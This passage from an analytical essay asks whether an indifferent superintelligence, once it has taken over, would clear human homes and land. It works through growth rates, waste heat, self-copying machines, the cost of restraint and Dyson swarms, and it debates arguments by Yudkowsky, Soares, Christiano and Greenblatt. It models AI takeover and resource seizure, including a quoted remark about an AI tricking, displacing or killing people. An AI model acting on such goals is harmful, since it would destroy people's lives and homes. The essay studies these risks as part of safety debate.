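The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make the same point about AI. Answering questions on Reddit in 2015, he said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the valley without hating ants. That person wants the valley and has no use for the ants' bodies or their nest. This makes it a better comparison for land clearance than Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, which concerns materials.

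Hawking's anthill example supports only a local conclusion, though. A dam floods one valley, and the ants in the next valley survive. To conclude that humanity would end, we must also assume that the AI would want nearly all the land, and the example gives no reason to think so.

People are also less indifferent to ants than the story implies. German law protects red wood ants, and a developer who finds a nest on a building site may have to pay for specialists to dig it up and move it. The rule passed because enough people liked the ants, or the forests they live in, not because the ants could bargain for it. Moving a nest also costs little compared with the price of a factory.

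### Why there are still ants

The LessWrong reader in the 2025 exchange used ants to argue the opposite. People sometimes step on anthills, the reader said, but ants carry on because what they do has so little to do with what people want.

Ants have survived in large numbers. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for every person. But ants are a favorable example because they are small, breed fast and can live in a crack in the pavement. Wild mammals, which need more room, now weigh only about a tenth as much as the world's livestock, largely because people hunted them and took their land. A human town depends on fields, a water supply and power lines, so its needs are closer to those of a bison herd than those of an anthill.

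One commenter replied that ants survive because they share our biology. People keep forests because they need the oxygen, and ants can live in most places that suit people. Machines would have no such reason to keep the Earth habitable.

The part about oxygen is weak, because burning every plant and animal on Earth would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People could fell all the forests and still breathe. The rest of the reply is stronger. People can't let the planet get so hot, dry or toxic that crops fail, and this limit incidentally protects many other species. A machine economy would lack that limit once it no longer needed human workers.

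Ants also benefit from the limits of human industry. Another commenter pointed out that we could cover every anthill with solar panels, but we don't make enough panels, don't yet need that much electricity and have cheaper places to put them. In the notation above, L is too low. The same commenter thought restraint towards nature was a recent fashion and recalled 20th-century schemes to turn the Amazon into cornfields. On this account, the survival of ants so far is weak evidence of how they would fare beside a civilisation with a thousand times our industry.

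A superintelligence might want something that humans don't and still need the land their buildings stand on. The difference would help if what it wanted were somewhere else, such as in the asteroid belt. But nobody in Kiruna had any use of their own for magnetite a kilometre underground, and the people of Lützerath weren't competing with RWE for lignite, yet people in both places lost their homes because they lived on top of the deposits.

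### Horses and cows

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the remark that people haven't killed all the cows by pointing to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors contributed as much to this decline as cars did. The decline also freed land for other uses, since growing feed for working animals had taken about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland at the peak.

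Horse numbers fell without anyone setting out to get rid of horses. A farmer who bought a tractor sold his team, often for slaughter, or worked it until it was too old and didn't breed another. The number of horses fell by an average of about 5% a year, which removed nearly nine in ten within a working lifetime.

The comparison with horses is good evidence about creatures that depend on an employer. It shows that being useful protects them only until something cheaper can do the job, and the same applies to the power stations an early AI would need. It is weaker evidence about people, who can have children without an employer's permission and can grow their own food if they have land. An AI that replaced every worker would leave people much poorer, but it would have to take or ruin the land to make their numbers fall as the horses' did.

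The United States has close to 7 million horses today, and most owners keep them for riding, sport or company. Soares accepts that these horses are around because some people like them, and he allows the same exception for humans. The exception is real but not especially comforting, because people kept the kinds of horse they enjoyed riding, while heavy farm breeds such as the Suffolk Punch nearly died out.

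Cattle are still useful, and there are about 1.5 billion of them. Soares expects their numbers to fall steeply too if lab-grown meat becomes cheap. Nobody has tested this, because cultured meat is still a tiny business. Even if he is wrong, cattle give little reason for hope, because farmers raise them for slaughter.

### What would protect a house from an AI

The householders in Kiruna had a law that set a price for their homes, a council that could refuse to rezone the land and an employer that needed them to stay. Heukamp had much less leverage in Lützerath, but the courts still required RWE to follow a procedure and pay compensation. A superintelligence that can act without anyone's consent does not need to obey a court or wait for a planning decision. Like LKAB, it would have a reason to look after its workers for as long as it needed them. After that, people would depend on it liking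 them, as people like horses, or on outside incentives such as trade.

An indifferent AI might still leave a street alone because it had better places to build. Suppose it wanted the 200 square metres under the Michigan house for solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. In about seven weeks, the panels would generate the 30 GJ that the excavator burned, and in under four months they would match the energy saved by recycling the house's metals. By this measure the plot is far more valuable than the house, but the AI could get the same electricity from 200 square metres of equally sunny desert without demolishing anything. It could also put panels on the house's roof.

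The usefulness of land is a poor guide to whether a city on it would survive. A mine, a harbour or a reservoir has to go in a particular place, and an indifferent AI would remove whatever was there if the site's advantage over the alternatives outweighed the effort of clearing it. Most factories and solar farms can go almost anywhere, so homes on ordinary ground would be fairly safe from them until the good empty sites ran out. How soon that happened would depend on how fast the machine economy grew.

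## Industry that keeps growing on Earth

People who expect a superintelligence to take everything often argue from scale. An industry that keeps growing can build its solar farms on empty desert at first, but it eventually runs out of desert and needs land that people have built on, such as suburbs. The argument doesn't require any particular house to be worth much, because growth makes one low-value plot after another worth taking.

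One commenter in the 2025 LessWrong exchange thought a superintelligent economy would grow by at least 33% a year and so reach one dollar for every atom in the solar system in less than 300 years. The commenter expected that by then there would be plenty of demand for turning anthills into computers.

### A dollar for every atom

The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion (10¹⁴ dollars) a year, and the Earth has about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, so output would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁶ to reach a dollar per atom. At 33% a year it grows tenfold every eight years, so this would take about 290 years. Most of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, which has about 10⁵⁷, and reaching a dollar for each of those would take about 350 years. The commenter's figure is right for the Earth and about fifty years too short for the solar system, which makes little difference to the argument.

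At a dollar per atom, a gram of iron would correspond to about 10²² dollars of output a year, a hundred million times what the world produces now. This calculation shows that growth of 33% a year can't last three centuries unless industry expands to use all the matter within reach, or output comes to consist of things that need hardly any matter. It is not a forecast. Growth of 3% a year would reach the same level of output in about 2,800 years, so the human economy has this problem too.

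The calculation doesn't show that growth will go on that long. An AI might stop at a millionth of that size because it had run out of energy, couldn't get rid of the heat, or already had what it wanted. A dollar per atom is also an average. Whether an enormously rich economy collects one more tonne of rubble depends on what it would gain from that tonne, which could be nothing.

For the fate of a city, the first dozen doublings matter much more than the last hundred.

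### How fast machines could build more machines

The commenter didn't say where the 33% came from. It means doubling every 2.4 years, which is slower than recent estimates for a fully automated economy.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has done the most detailed calculations. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, and replaces the workers with robots and chips. He calculates that the economy could then double roughly every year if it reinvested all its output, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

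This assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, let alone a superintelligence. Growth is fast because robots remove the shortage of workers. Today a country gains little by building factories it can't staff, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

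Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025, with production doubling every six months. It also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, would currently limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

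Worse ores would hardly slow growth. In the technical post *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne after the economy has doubled several times. That would lengthen the economy's doubling time by about a week. It is less clear whether chip production would limit growth. One commenter thought semiconductor plants might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder replied that they are too small a share of the equipment for that, but said he hadn't looked into it in detail.

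Another commenter asked who would buy all this, since nobody wants a new car every other day. That's a fair question about an economy that people control, but it has less force here because an AI that wants more machines doesn't need customers. A reply compared the AI to someone building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native creatures want the product. If the natives live on top of something useful, the builder can pay them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

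Better methods would shorten the doubling time. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* gives four to eight months for an economy that uses only techniques people have already used somewhere, but picks them to suit cheap robot labour. The largest saving in capital comes from getting rid of the offices and shops that exist only to house human workers, so an office block's value in use to this economy is about zero. The economy would also build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because the stock of machines would grow so fast that one designed to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all its life. An agent that planned this way would gain very little from a brick warehouse's ability to stand for a century.

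*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* looks only at power supply and allows for decades of engineering progress. Its solar panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would roll out over the ground, staple down and replace after a year. The whole system, including batteries, power lines and factories, could double in ten days to a month. Binder doesn't claim that the whole economy could grow as fast, since robots and chips need much longer supply chains.

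All of these are maximum rates. Someone who cross-posted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. What is possible better predicts the growth of an AI that wants to expand and already has the power to do as it likes than the growth of a human economy. But an AI whose goals didn't require more machines wouldn't grow at any of these rates.

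### Running out of empty land

Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's solar film would generate about 6,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). People now use about 20 TW, so an industry powered this way could grow about 300-fold, or just over eight doublings, before it ran out of land.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to grow 300-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong commenter's 33% a year | 2.4 years | 20 years |
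| 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 14 years |
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year | 8 years |
| Known methods chosen to suit robots | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 5½ years |
| Advanced solar power, if nothing else held it back | 10 days to 1 month | 3 to 8 months |

The last column leaves out the slow start and assumes that power use grows in step with output. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit for growth, estimating that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture by a factor of about 3,000. Starting from 20 TW, that would be half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the agent would have to cover much of the sea as well and use far better panels. But a limit ten times higher adds only about three doublings.

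Exponential growth also means that the land runs out suddenly. Suppose a fifth of the land is desert where nobody lives. An industry that has just filled the desert will need all the rest after 2.3 more doublings, a little over two years if it doubles annually. Until the desert is full, people in cities might reasonably think the machines have no use for their land.

The advantage of a building's site over the best empty one (L in the notation for land clearance) starts near zero and rises to the full value of the plot once the empty plots are gone. If an agent still wanted more power at that point and couldn't get it more easily at sea or in space, it would clear the suburb.

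Scrap would become more attractive at the same time. Covering all the land with solar panels would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, according to the table in part 4 of Binder's series. Known resources are 1,500 million tonnes, which would run out when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land, unless the agent switched to aluminium. Copper in a wall would then be worth as much to the agent as a motor made from it. Still, people have mined only about 700 million tonnes of copper in all of history, so stripping every city would provide about an eighth of what the agent needed.

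### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use, whether in motors or chips, ends up as heat. At present this heat adds little to global warming. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that humanity's energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much.

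The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and sends the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. If machines release heat from a source that was previously locked away, such as uranium, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too. The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a modest rise in temperature gets rid of a lot of heat. If x is the machines' heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, the warming is

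T × [(1 + x)^¼ − 1]

where T is the temperature beforehand. The table uses the Earth's effective temperature, 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which is the temperature at which a planet with no atmosphere would radiate away the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Greenhouse gases make the ground about 33 degrees warmer than that.

| Machine heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Years to reach it at 33% a year | Years if use doubles annually | Warming before feedbacks |
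|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 14 | 6 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 600 | 22 | 9 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 30 | 13 | 48 °C |

The real warming would be greater than the table suggests, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. It would also come later, because the oceans heat up slowly. Heat would build up fastest near the machines. Balbi and Lingam note that waste heat already noticeably warms large, dense cities, so people living beside a big industrial region would suffer from the heat long before the global average temperature rose much.

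The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Growth in energy use has slowed since then. From the 12 TW that Freitas (1999) gives for 1998 in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the world's energy use has grown by a little over 2% a year. At that pace, it would take about 180 years to reach even the first row of the table.

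The heat would harm buildings much less than people. Brick and concrete are undamaged at 60 °C, but gardens would die, fires would be frequent and nobody would be there to make repairs. Coastal cities would eventually flood, because melting all the ice on land would raise the sea by about 65 metres. That would take about 9 × 10²⁴ joules. Machines releasing as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun would produce that much in two and a half years, but the ice would take longer to melt because most of the heat would go elsewhere.

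#### Where the power comes from

To reach the bottom row, the agent's industry would need nuclear power on a huge scale, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Even by generous estimates, all the coal in the ground would last only a month or two at 120,000 TW.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the sunlight they absorb would have reached the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that panels add heat only to the extent that they reflect less sunlight than the surface they cover. If land reflects a little over 20% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%, then covering all the land would add roughly 3,000 TW, which would cause about 2 °C of warming by the formula above. An AI that relied on ground-level solar power would therefore take people's farmland well before the heat killed them.

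Carbon dioxide could do serious damage sooner than either. Binder's one-year doubling time assumes that the economy burns fossil fuels. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown a few times over, while coal and gas could last much longer. He treats climate damage as the real limit on burning them, but it would limit only someone who minds the damage.

#### More output from the same power

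An economy can grow without using more energy if it becomes more efficient. Today's chips do trillions of times more operations per joule than the machines of the 1940s, so an AI that mostly wanted computation could get much more of it from a fixed supply of power.

Metal production has much less room to become more efficient. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that chemistry requires, according to part 4 of Binder's series, and the energy needed for the whole solar system he designs could fall by a factor of three or four at best. That would let an industry that makes physical machines double its output about twice before it had to use more power to make more of them.

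A blog post, *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), goes further and argues that efficiency raises total energy use, because people use more energy services when they become cheaper. It concludes that AI can't set off explosive growth because physical limits would constrain it too soon. The limits are real, but the table puts them six to thirteen doublings away. Six doublings would make the economy about 60 times its present size, which would count as explosive growth by any ordinary standard. The conclusion also assumes that someone would want to stop growing. People would have a reason to stop if heat made farming impossible, but a superintelligence might not, since much industrial equipment runs well at 60 °C.

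Even an indifferent AI would have some reason to limit warming. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit is proportional to absolute temperature, so 48 degrees of warming would raise it by about a sixth. That increase is small compared with a sixfold increase in power, let alone a 6,000-fold one.

#### The oceans as coolant

Yudkowsky and Soares think the heat would give an AI a reason to use up the oceans. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that an AI would start on a planet with vast oceans "waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant for computation".

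They give no figures, but we can make a rough estimate. The oceans weigh about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and heating a kilogram of seawater to boiling and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 MJ. Boiling them all away would therefore take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines producing as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun would need about 900 years. To finish in ten years, the agent would need over 500,000 times as much power as humanity uses now.

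Boiling the oceans also wouldn't remove heat from the planet. The steam would stay in the atmosphere and trap infrared radiation, making everything harder to cool. An agent in a great hurry could use the oceans to absorb heat once, but it would still need to radiate heat to space. Pumping seawater through data centres, as some operators already do, is much more plausible, and it would heat the coasts without emptying the sea. If the oceans boiled at all, it would probably be a late result of reckless growth, and people on land would have died of the heat long before.

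### Machines that eat living things

The fastest growth would come from molecular machines that copy themselves, if anyone could build them. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, studied how quickly such machines could convert every living thing on Earth into more machines. He estimated that the simplest possible device would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed the copying, a single device and its copies could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

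Freitas also considered what would slow the process. Machines released at a single point would take weeks to spread round the world on the wind, but releasing them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow the copying by a factor of up to 41. Heat was harder to get around. Freitas assumed that the chemistry would release about 100 MJ per kilogram, and found that machines working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months.

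The formula in the last section gives roughly the same result. Freitas put the weight of all living things at 5 trillion tonnes, so the total heat is 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 20 months that comes to about 10,000 TW, or 8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough for about 5 °C of warming. More recent estimates of the weight of living matter, including its water, are less than half as high, which would cut the time to about nine months.

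A superintelligence could take less than the 20 months. Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought that was about when people would notice and start fighting back. An AI that had already won would not need to hide, so it could finish in two months and warm the planet by about 40 °C, if its machines could withstand the heat.

Peter McCluskey objected that the machines needn't convert all the living matter to be fatal. They could turn a tenth of it into copies, store the rest for later, and spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. Carving up a forest kills it even if most of the chemistry comes later, and a house is likewise destroyed once it is taken apart. Knocking down the Michigan house would take about 0.1 MJ per kilogram, based on the earlier estimate of 30 GJ. That is a thousandth of what Freitas allowed for converting living matter, so heat would not slow demolition.

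Freitas largely set aside machines that consume rock, because ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Brick and concrete also contain very little. Machines of the kind he described would consume a town's trees, gardens and roof timbers for energy, but would gain little by taking apart the walls.

### What restraint would cost

An AI could avoid all this by growing more carefully. It might build in deserts, limit the heat it releases and move heavy industry into space early. That would slow its growth, and several people have guessed by how much.

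Christiano guessed, in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. He said the answer depended heavily on how the AI's growth played out, and that the delay would be hours or days under the views of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, which he found implausible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would slow the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Alexey Turchin, who has written about what human atoms would be worth to an AI, guessed that leaving the Earth entirely alone would mean a delay of about a year, give or take a factor of ten.

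None of these estimates comes with a full calculation, and they aren't all estimates of the same thing. Greenblatt notes that an AI could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. He expects preserving the Earth to take more resources than that, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. The lowest estimates are therefore for saving people, and are little guide to what saving their homes would take.

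The guesses vary so widely in part because they depend on how long industry takes to double. Suppose a careful AI caps its industry on Earth at 1% of absorbed sunlight and does the rest of its growth in space, while a careless one grows to 100% before it leaves. The careless AI gets 6.6 more doublings on Earth. If industry in space doubles just as fast, the careful AI loses only the time it takes to set up there. If industry doubles every ten days on Earth and every two weeks in space, the careful AI falls behind by about 26 days, which is close to Christiano's month. If the doubling times are one year on Earth and two years in space, it falls behind by more than six years.

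Giving up fossil fuels could also slow down an AI limited to today's methods. In Binder's calculations, an economy run by robots, without the human overheads, could double about every seven months using fossil fuels and about every seventeen months using only solar power. That difference would delay a 300-fold expansion by up to seven years. An AI with the thin solar film would avoid this delay, since the film reproduces faster than today's coal plants do.

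Sparing the land people use would delay industry less. Towns and cities cover about 1% of the land, so an industry that used all the rest would be 1% smaller than one that used their land too. If it doubled every year, it would make up the difference in about five days. Cropland takes up roughly another tenth, and sparing that as well would raise the delay to two months. If the industry doubled every ten days, sparing both would delay it by less than two days.

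#### From months to galaxies

The *delay cost* is the share of its final resources that an agent loses by expanding later or more slowly. An AI that wants to settle the universe would mainly lose distant galaxies. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, even light that sets off today can never reach anything more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Leaving a year later reduces a traveller's reach by one light year, measured at today's distances.

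The region the AI can reach is a sphere, so its volume depends on the cube of its radius. A year's delay shrinks the radius by one part in 16.5 billion and the volume by about three times that fraction, so the AI loses about one part in 5.5 billion of everything it could have reached. With a month's delay, it loses about one part in 66 billion. An AI with slower spacecraft would reach a smaller region but lose about the same fraction of it each year.

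This fits Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth. Turchin estimated the loss from a year's delay at roughly a billionth, which is about five times too high but reasonable for a guess. Even seven years without fossil fuels would mean losing only about one part in 800 million.

In absolute terms, the loss from delay is enormous. If the reachable region holds ten or twenty billion sizeable galaxies, a year's delay puts two to four of them, each with billions of stars, permanently out of reach. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives this permanent loss of galaxies as the reason time matters. An agent that gives no value at all to people or cities would have no reason to accept the loss of even a few galaxies. The loss's small size relative to the whole therefore doesn't protect anyone from a strictly indifferent AI, but it does mean that even a very slight reason to spare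 people could outweigh the loss.

### When a month is expensive

Delay matters much more to an AI that wants results soon than to one that cares about the far future. If an AI values results 5% less for each year they arrive late, as a business might, a month's delay reduces their value by about 0.4%. That is hundreds of millions of times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach in that month. Greenblatt treats the loss from restraint as small enough for an AI to accept until a month's delay takes away much more than one millionth of what it wants. An AI would pass that point if it discounted the future by more than about a thousandth of one percent a year, a rate far below what any company or government uses.

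Impatience would also change which resources the AI wanted. If it discounted the future by even 1% a year, anything it got 5,000 years from now would be worth practically nothing to it, so it would leave distant galaxies out of its plans. The Earth's oil fields, forests and ready-made copper would matter much more to it.

Greenblatt argues, somewhat reassuringly, that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with people in the meantime. But this helps only before the AI has taken over. Once in full control, an impatient AI would be the most dangerous kind to a city, because it would want whatever materials were closest.

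Rivalry has a similar effect on a patient AI. Suppose two AIs are the same size, and one stops growing for a month to protect the Earth. If they double every year, the one that pauses ends up 6% smaller than the other. If they double every ten days, it ends up one-eighth the size of its rival, and might lose a war or find that the rival has claimed the nearby stars. This gap is the reason for Christiano's worry about war between AIs.

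Industry could keep growing even if only some rivals were reckless. Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring one, and if the United States gives them up, China will get a far larger industrial base. He expects that someone would always allow them. Greenblatt thinks the same could happen with AIs, since a fast expansion by some of them would go ahead unless the others fought it or they all reached an agreement.

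Capable AIs might well reach an agreement not to race. Two AIs that expected an even fight could agree to split the accessible universe in half, and then neither would gain much by racing. Greenblatt counts a race as a problem only if the AIs can't coordinate effectively. They might be better at coordinating than governments are, because they could perhaps inspect each other's code or jointly build machines to enforce the deal. Nobody knows whether they could trust such inspections. An AI that was slightly ahead might also prefer to press its advantage.

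Soares had a different reason to doubt that there would be a long race. He told Christiano that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to get a decisive lead. If one AI can pull ahead quickly, the fighting will end before any AI needs the steel in buildings. The evidence on doubling times partly supports both of them. If industry doubles every ten days, a small lead can become decisive within months, but during those months each day of restraint would be a severe disadvantage.

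If AIs reached a settlement with each other, they would again lose little by sparing the Earth, but the settlement wouldn't give them a reason to spare it. Two AIs indifferent to humans could divide up the stars peacefully and still treat every city as land they could use.

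## Collecting the Sun's light

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the light the Sun gives off. An agent whose industry had outgrown the planet could collect most of the rest with a Dyson swarm, and building one wouldn't require any houses or land on Earth.

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page paper in which he suggested that astronomers look for the heat of alien industry. He calculated that industry growing by 1% a year would be a trillion times larger after about 3,000 years. He imagined a shell two or three metres thick around the Sun, made out of Jupiter, and estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. A solid shell would be very unstable, and according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Dyson soon told his critics that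 he had been thinking of a swarm of separate collectors.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a smaller project in much more detail. It argues that a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send probes to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have reached us. Launching the probes takes a lot of energy, so the plan starts by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors.

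Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They would use the power to mine rock and launch it into space, where factories would turn it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, speeding up both the mining and the production of more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching a collector becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock, and that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. They allow five years to turn each load of rock into working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

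Each square metre of collector weighs about 4 kilograms, so the machines have to lift about 8 kilograms of rock to make it, using 9 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. In orbit near Mercury, it would supply that energy in under three days, so the five years of processing account for nearly all the delay. If a superintelligence could cut the processing time to six months, the same assumptions would give a total of roughly six years.

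Because of the processing time, Mercury would also disappear before the Earth got noticeably darker. Most of the rock would leave between years 27 and 31, so most of the collectors would start operating between years 32 and 36. People on Earth would have almost normal sunlight for three decades and then lose nearly all of it in about five years.

#### Why Mercury comes before the Earth

Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 79 minutes. Taking the Earth apart would require 2.5 × 10³² joules, or about seven and a half days of the Sun's output. The Earth has 18 times as much matter, but it also takes nearly eight times as much energy per kilogram. Mercury also has no thick atmosphere to launch through, is about 70% metal, and gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth.

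An agent limited to the sunlight that falls on the Earth would need about 45 million years to collect enough energy to take the planet apart. The Earth as a whole is therefore safe until the agent has a large power supply elsewhere, and Mercury is the easiest place to start building one. After that, a shortage of energy would no longer protect anything on the surface. The Sun takes about 0.2 milliseconds to give off the minimum energy needed to lift everything people have built out of the Earth's gravity.

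The seven and a half days is a measure of energy, and the work would take far longer. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, objects that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would melt its own machinery. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. The post concludes that heat would start to limit the work after about two decades and could add decades to millennia.

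The formula behind that objection gives about 850 years for taking Mercury apart and about 17,000 for the Earth. This assumes that every joule of lifting produces a joule of heat, and that the machines can work on ground at 2,000 kelvin, about where rock melts. Heat is a good reason to doubt that an agent would quickly take the whole Earth apart, but it gives little reason to think the cities would be spared, since they are on the surface and would be among the first material removed.

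It also does little to prevent a swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If the collectors weighed a hundredth of Armstrong and Sandberg's average figure, the agent would need only about 1% of Mercury and could lift it in 14 years at the same temperature. Asteroids would also help, because they are small and spread out, so they lose heat more easily.

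### One part in 2.2 billion

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time the Sun's light reaches the Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is one divided by the other:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

With R at 6,371 kilometres and d at 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same fraction but also puts it at "around 0.0000045 percent", which is a hundred times too high. The correct figure is 0.000000045 percent.

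*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and that fraction of it is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that collects all the Sun's light won't leave some for Earth just because it has so much, any more than Arnault will give you $77 because he is rich.

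He is answering the specific argument that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is large, and the comparison works against that argument. An agent that leaves a gap in its swarm has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, and it gets nothing in return unless something in its goals favours the Earth. The size of the solar system makes the sunlight it gives up a smaller share of its resources, but doesn't give it a reason to leave the gap.

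The comparison leaves open whether the AI would want to leave the Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but only if he wanted one. The $77 figure alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would certainly darken the Earth, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. That conclusion also needs an argument about what such an AI would value, and an argument that people couldn't buy the sunlight through trade, which Yudkowsky makes separately.

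Even an agent in a hurry would lose extremely little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the finished swarm's power would launch probes at hundreds of millions of galaxies. If the swarm gave up only the Earth's share of sunlight, the launch would take about 10 microseconds longer. At a loss of two to four galaxies per year of delay, the agent would lose on average about a tenth of one star, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

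### Leaving a gap

One part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light hits the Earth, but a swarm would have to leave a larger share uncollected to let that light through. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from its edges takes a slightly different path to the Earth than light from its centre. For everyone on the day side to see the whole disc of the Sun, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 kilometres across.

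Such a hole would let out about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times what the Earth receives. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $2.3 million. Nearly all the extra light would miss the Earth, so the agent could catch it with more collectors beyond the Earth's orbit, though it would have to build and steer them. This would bring the loss back down towards the equivalent of $77.

The hole also has to follow the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance goes round the Sun in 88 days, so one orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would pass between the Earth and the Sun every 116 days, taking up to seven hours to cross the hole. The agent could let collectors pass through the hole, since a flat collector casts almost no shadow when it is edge-on to the Sun. Each one could turn edge-on as it entered and turn back as it left.

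An agent might prefer a fixed gap that needed no timing, such as an empty band around the swarm in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the band would only need to be as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun, and it would let out about 0.004% of the light. That is nearly 100,000 times the Earth's share, because light would escape along the whole orbit while the Earth occupies only a small part of it at any time. Allowing for the Sun's actual width raises the loss to about 0.7%, equivalent to $1.3 billion of Arnault's money.

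Orbiting collectors couldn't keep the band around the Earth's orbital plane empty in any case. The plane of every orbit round the Sun passes through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice per orbit, and one orbiting in that plane never leaves it. The collectors would have to turn edge-on to the Sun at every crossing.

A different design, the Dyson bubble, avoids this. Its very light reflectors hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) studies when such reflectors would remain in place. To hover, a perfect mirror would have to weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg's average collector is about 2,600 times too heavy.

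A swarm needs steering anyway, so steering is less of an extra burden. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself in about the time of one orbit around the Sun, as collectors hit each other and the fragments hit more collectors. Orderly orbits need correcting too. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), steeply tilted circular orbits can stretch into long ovals, and collisions start once orbits cross. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable, since the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. An agent that already tracks and steers every collector could add a rule about the Earth with little effort, but it would have to keep following the rule for as long as the swarm existed.

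### The heat of the swarm

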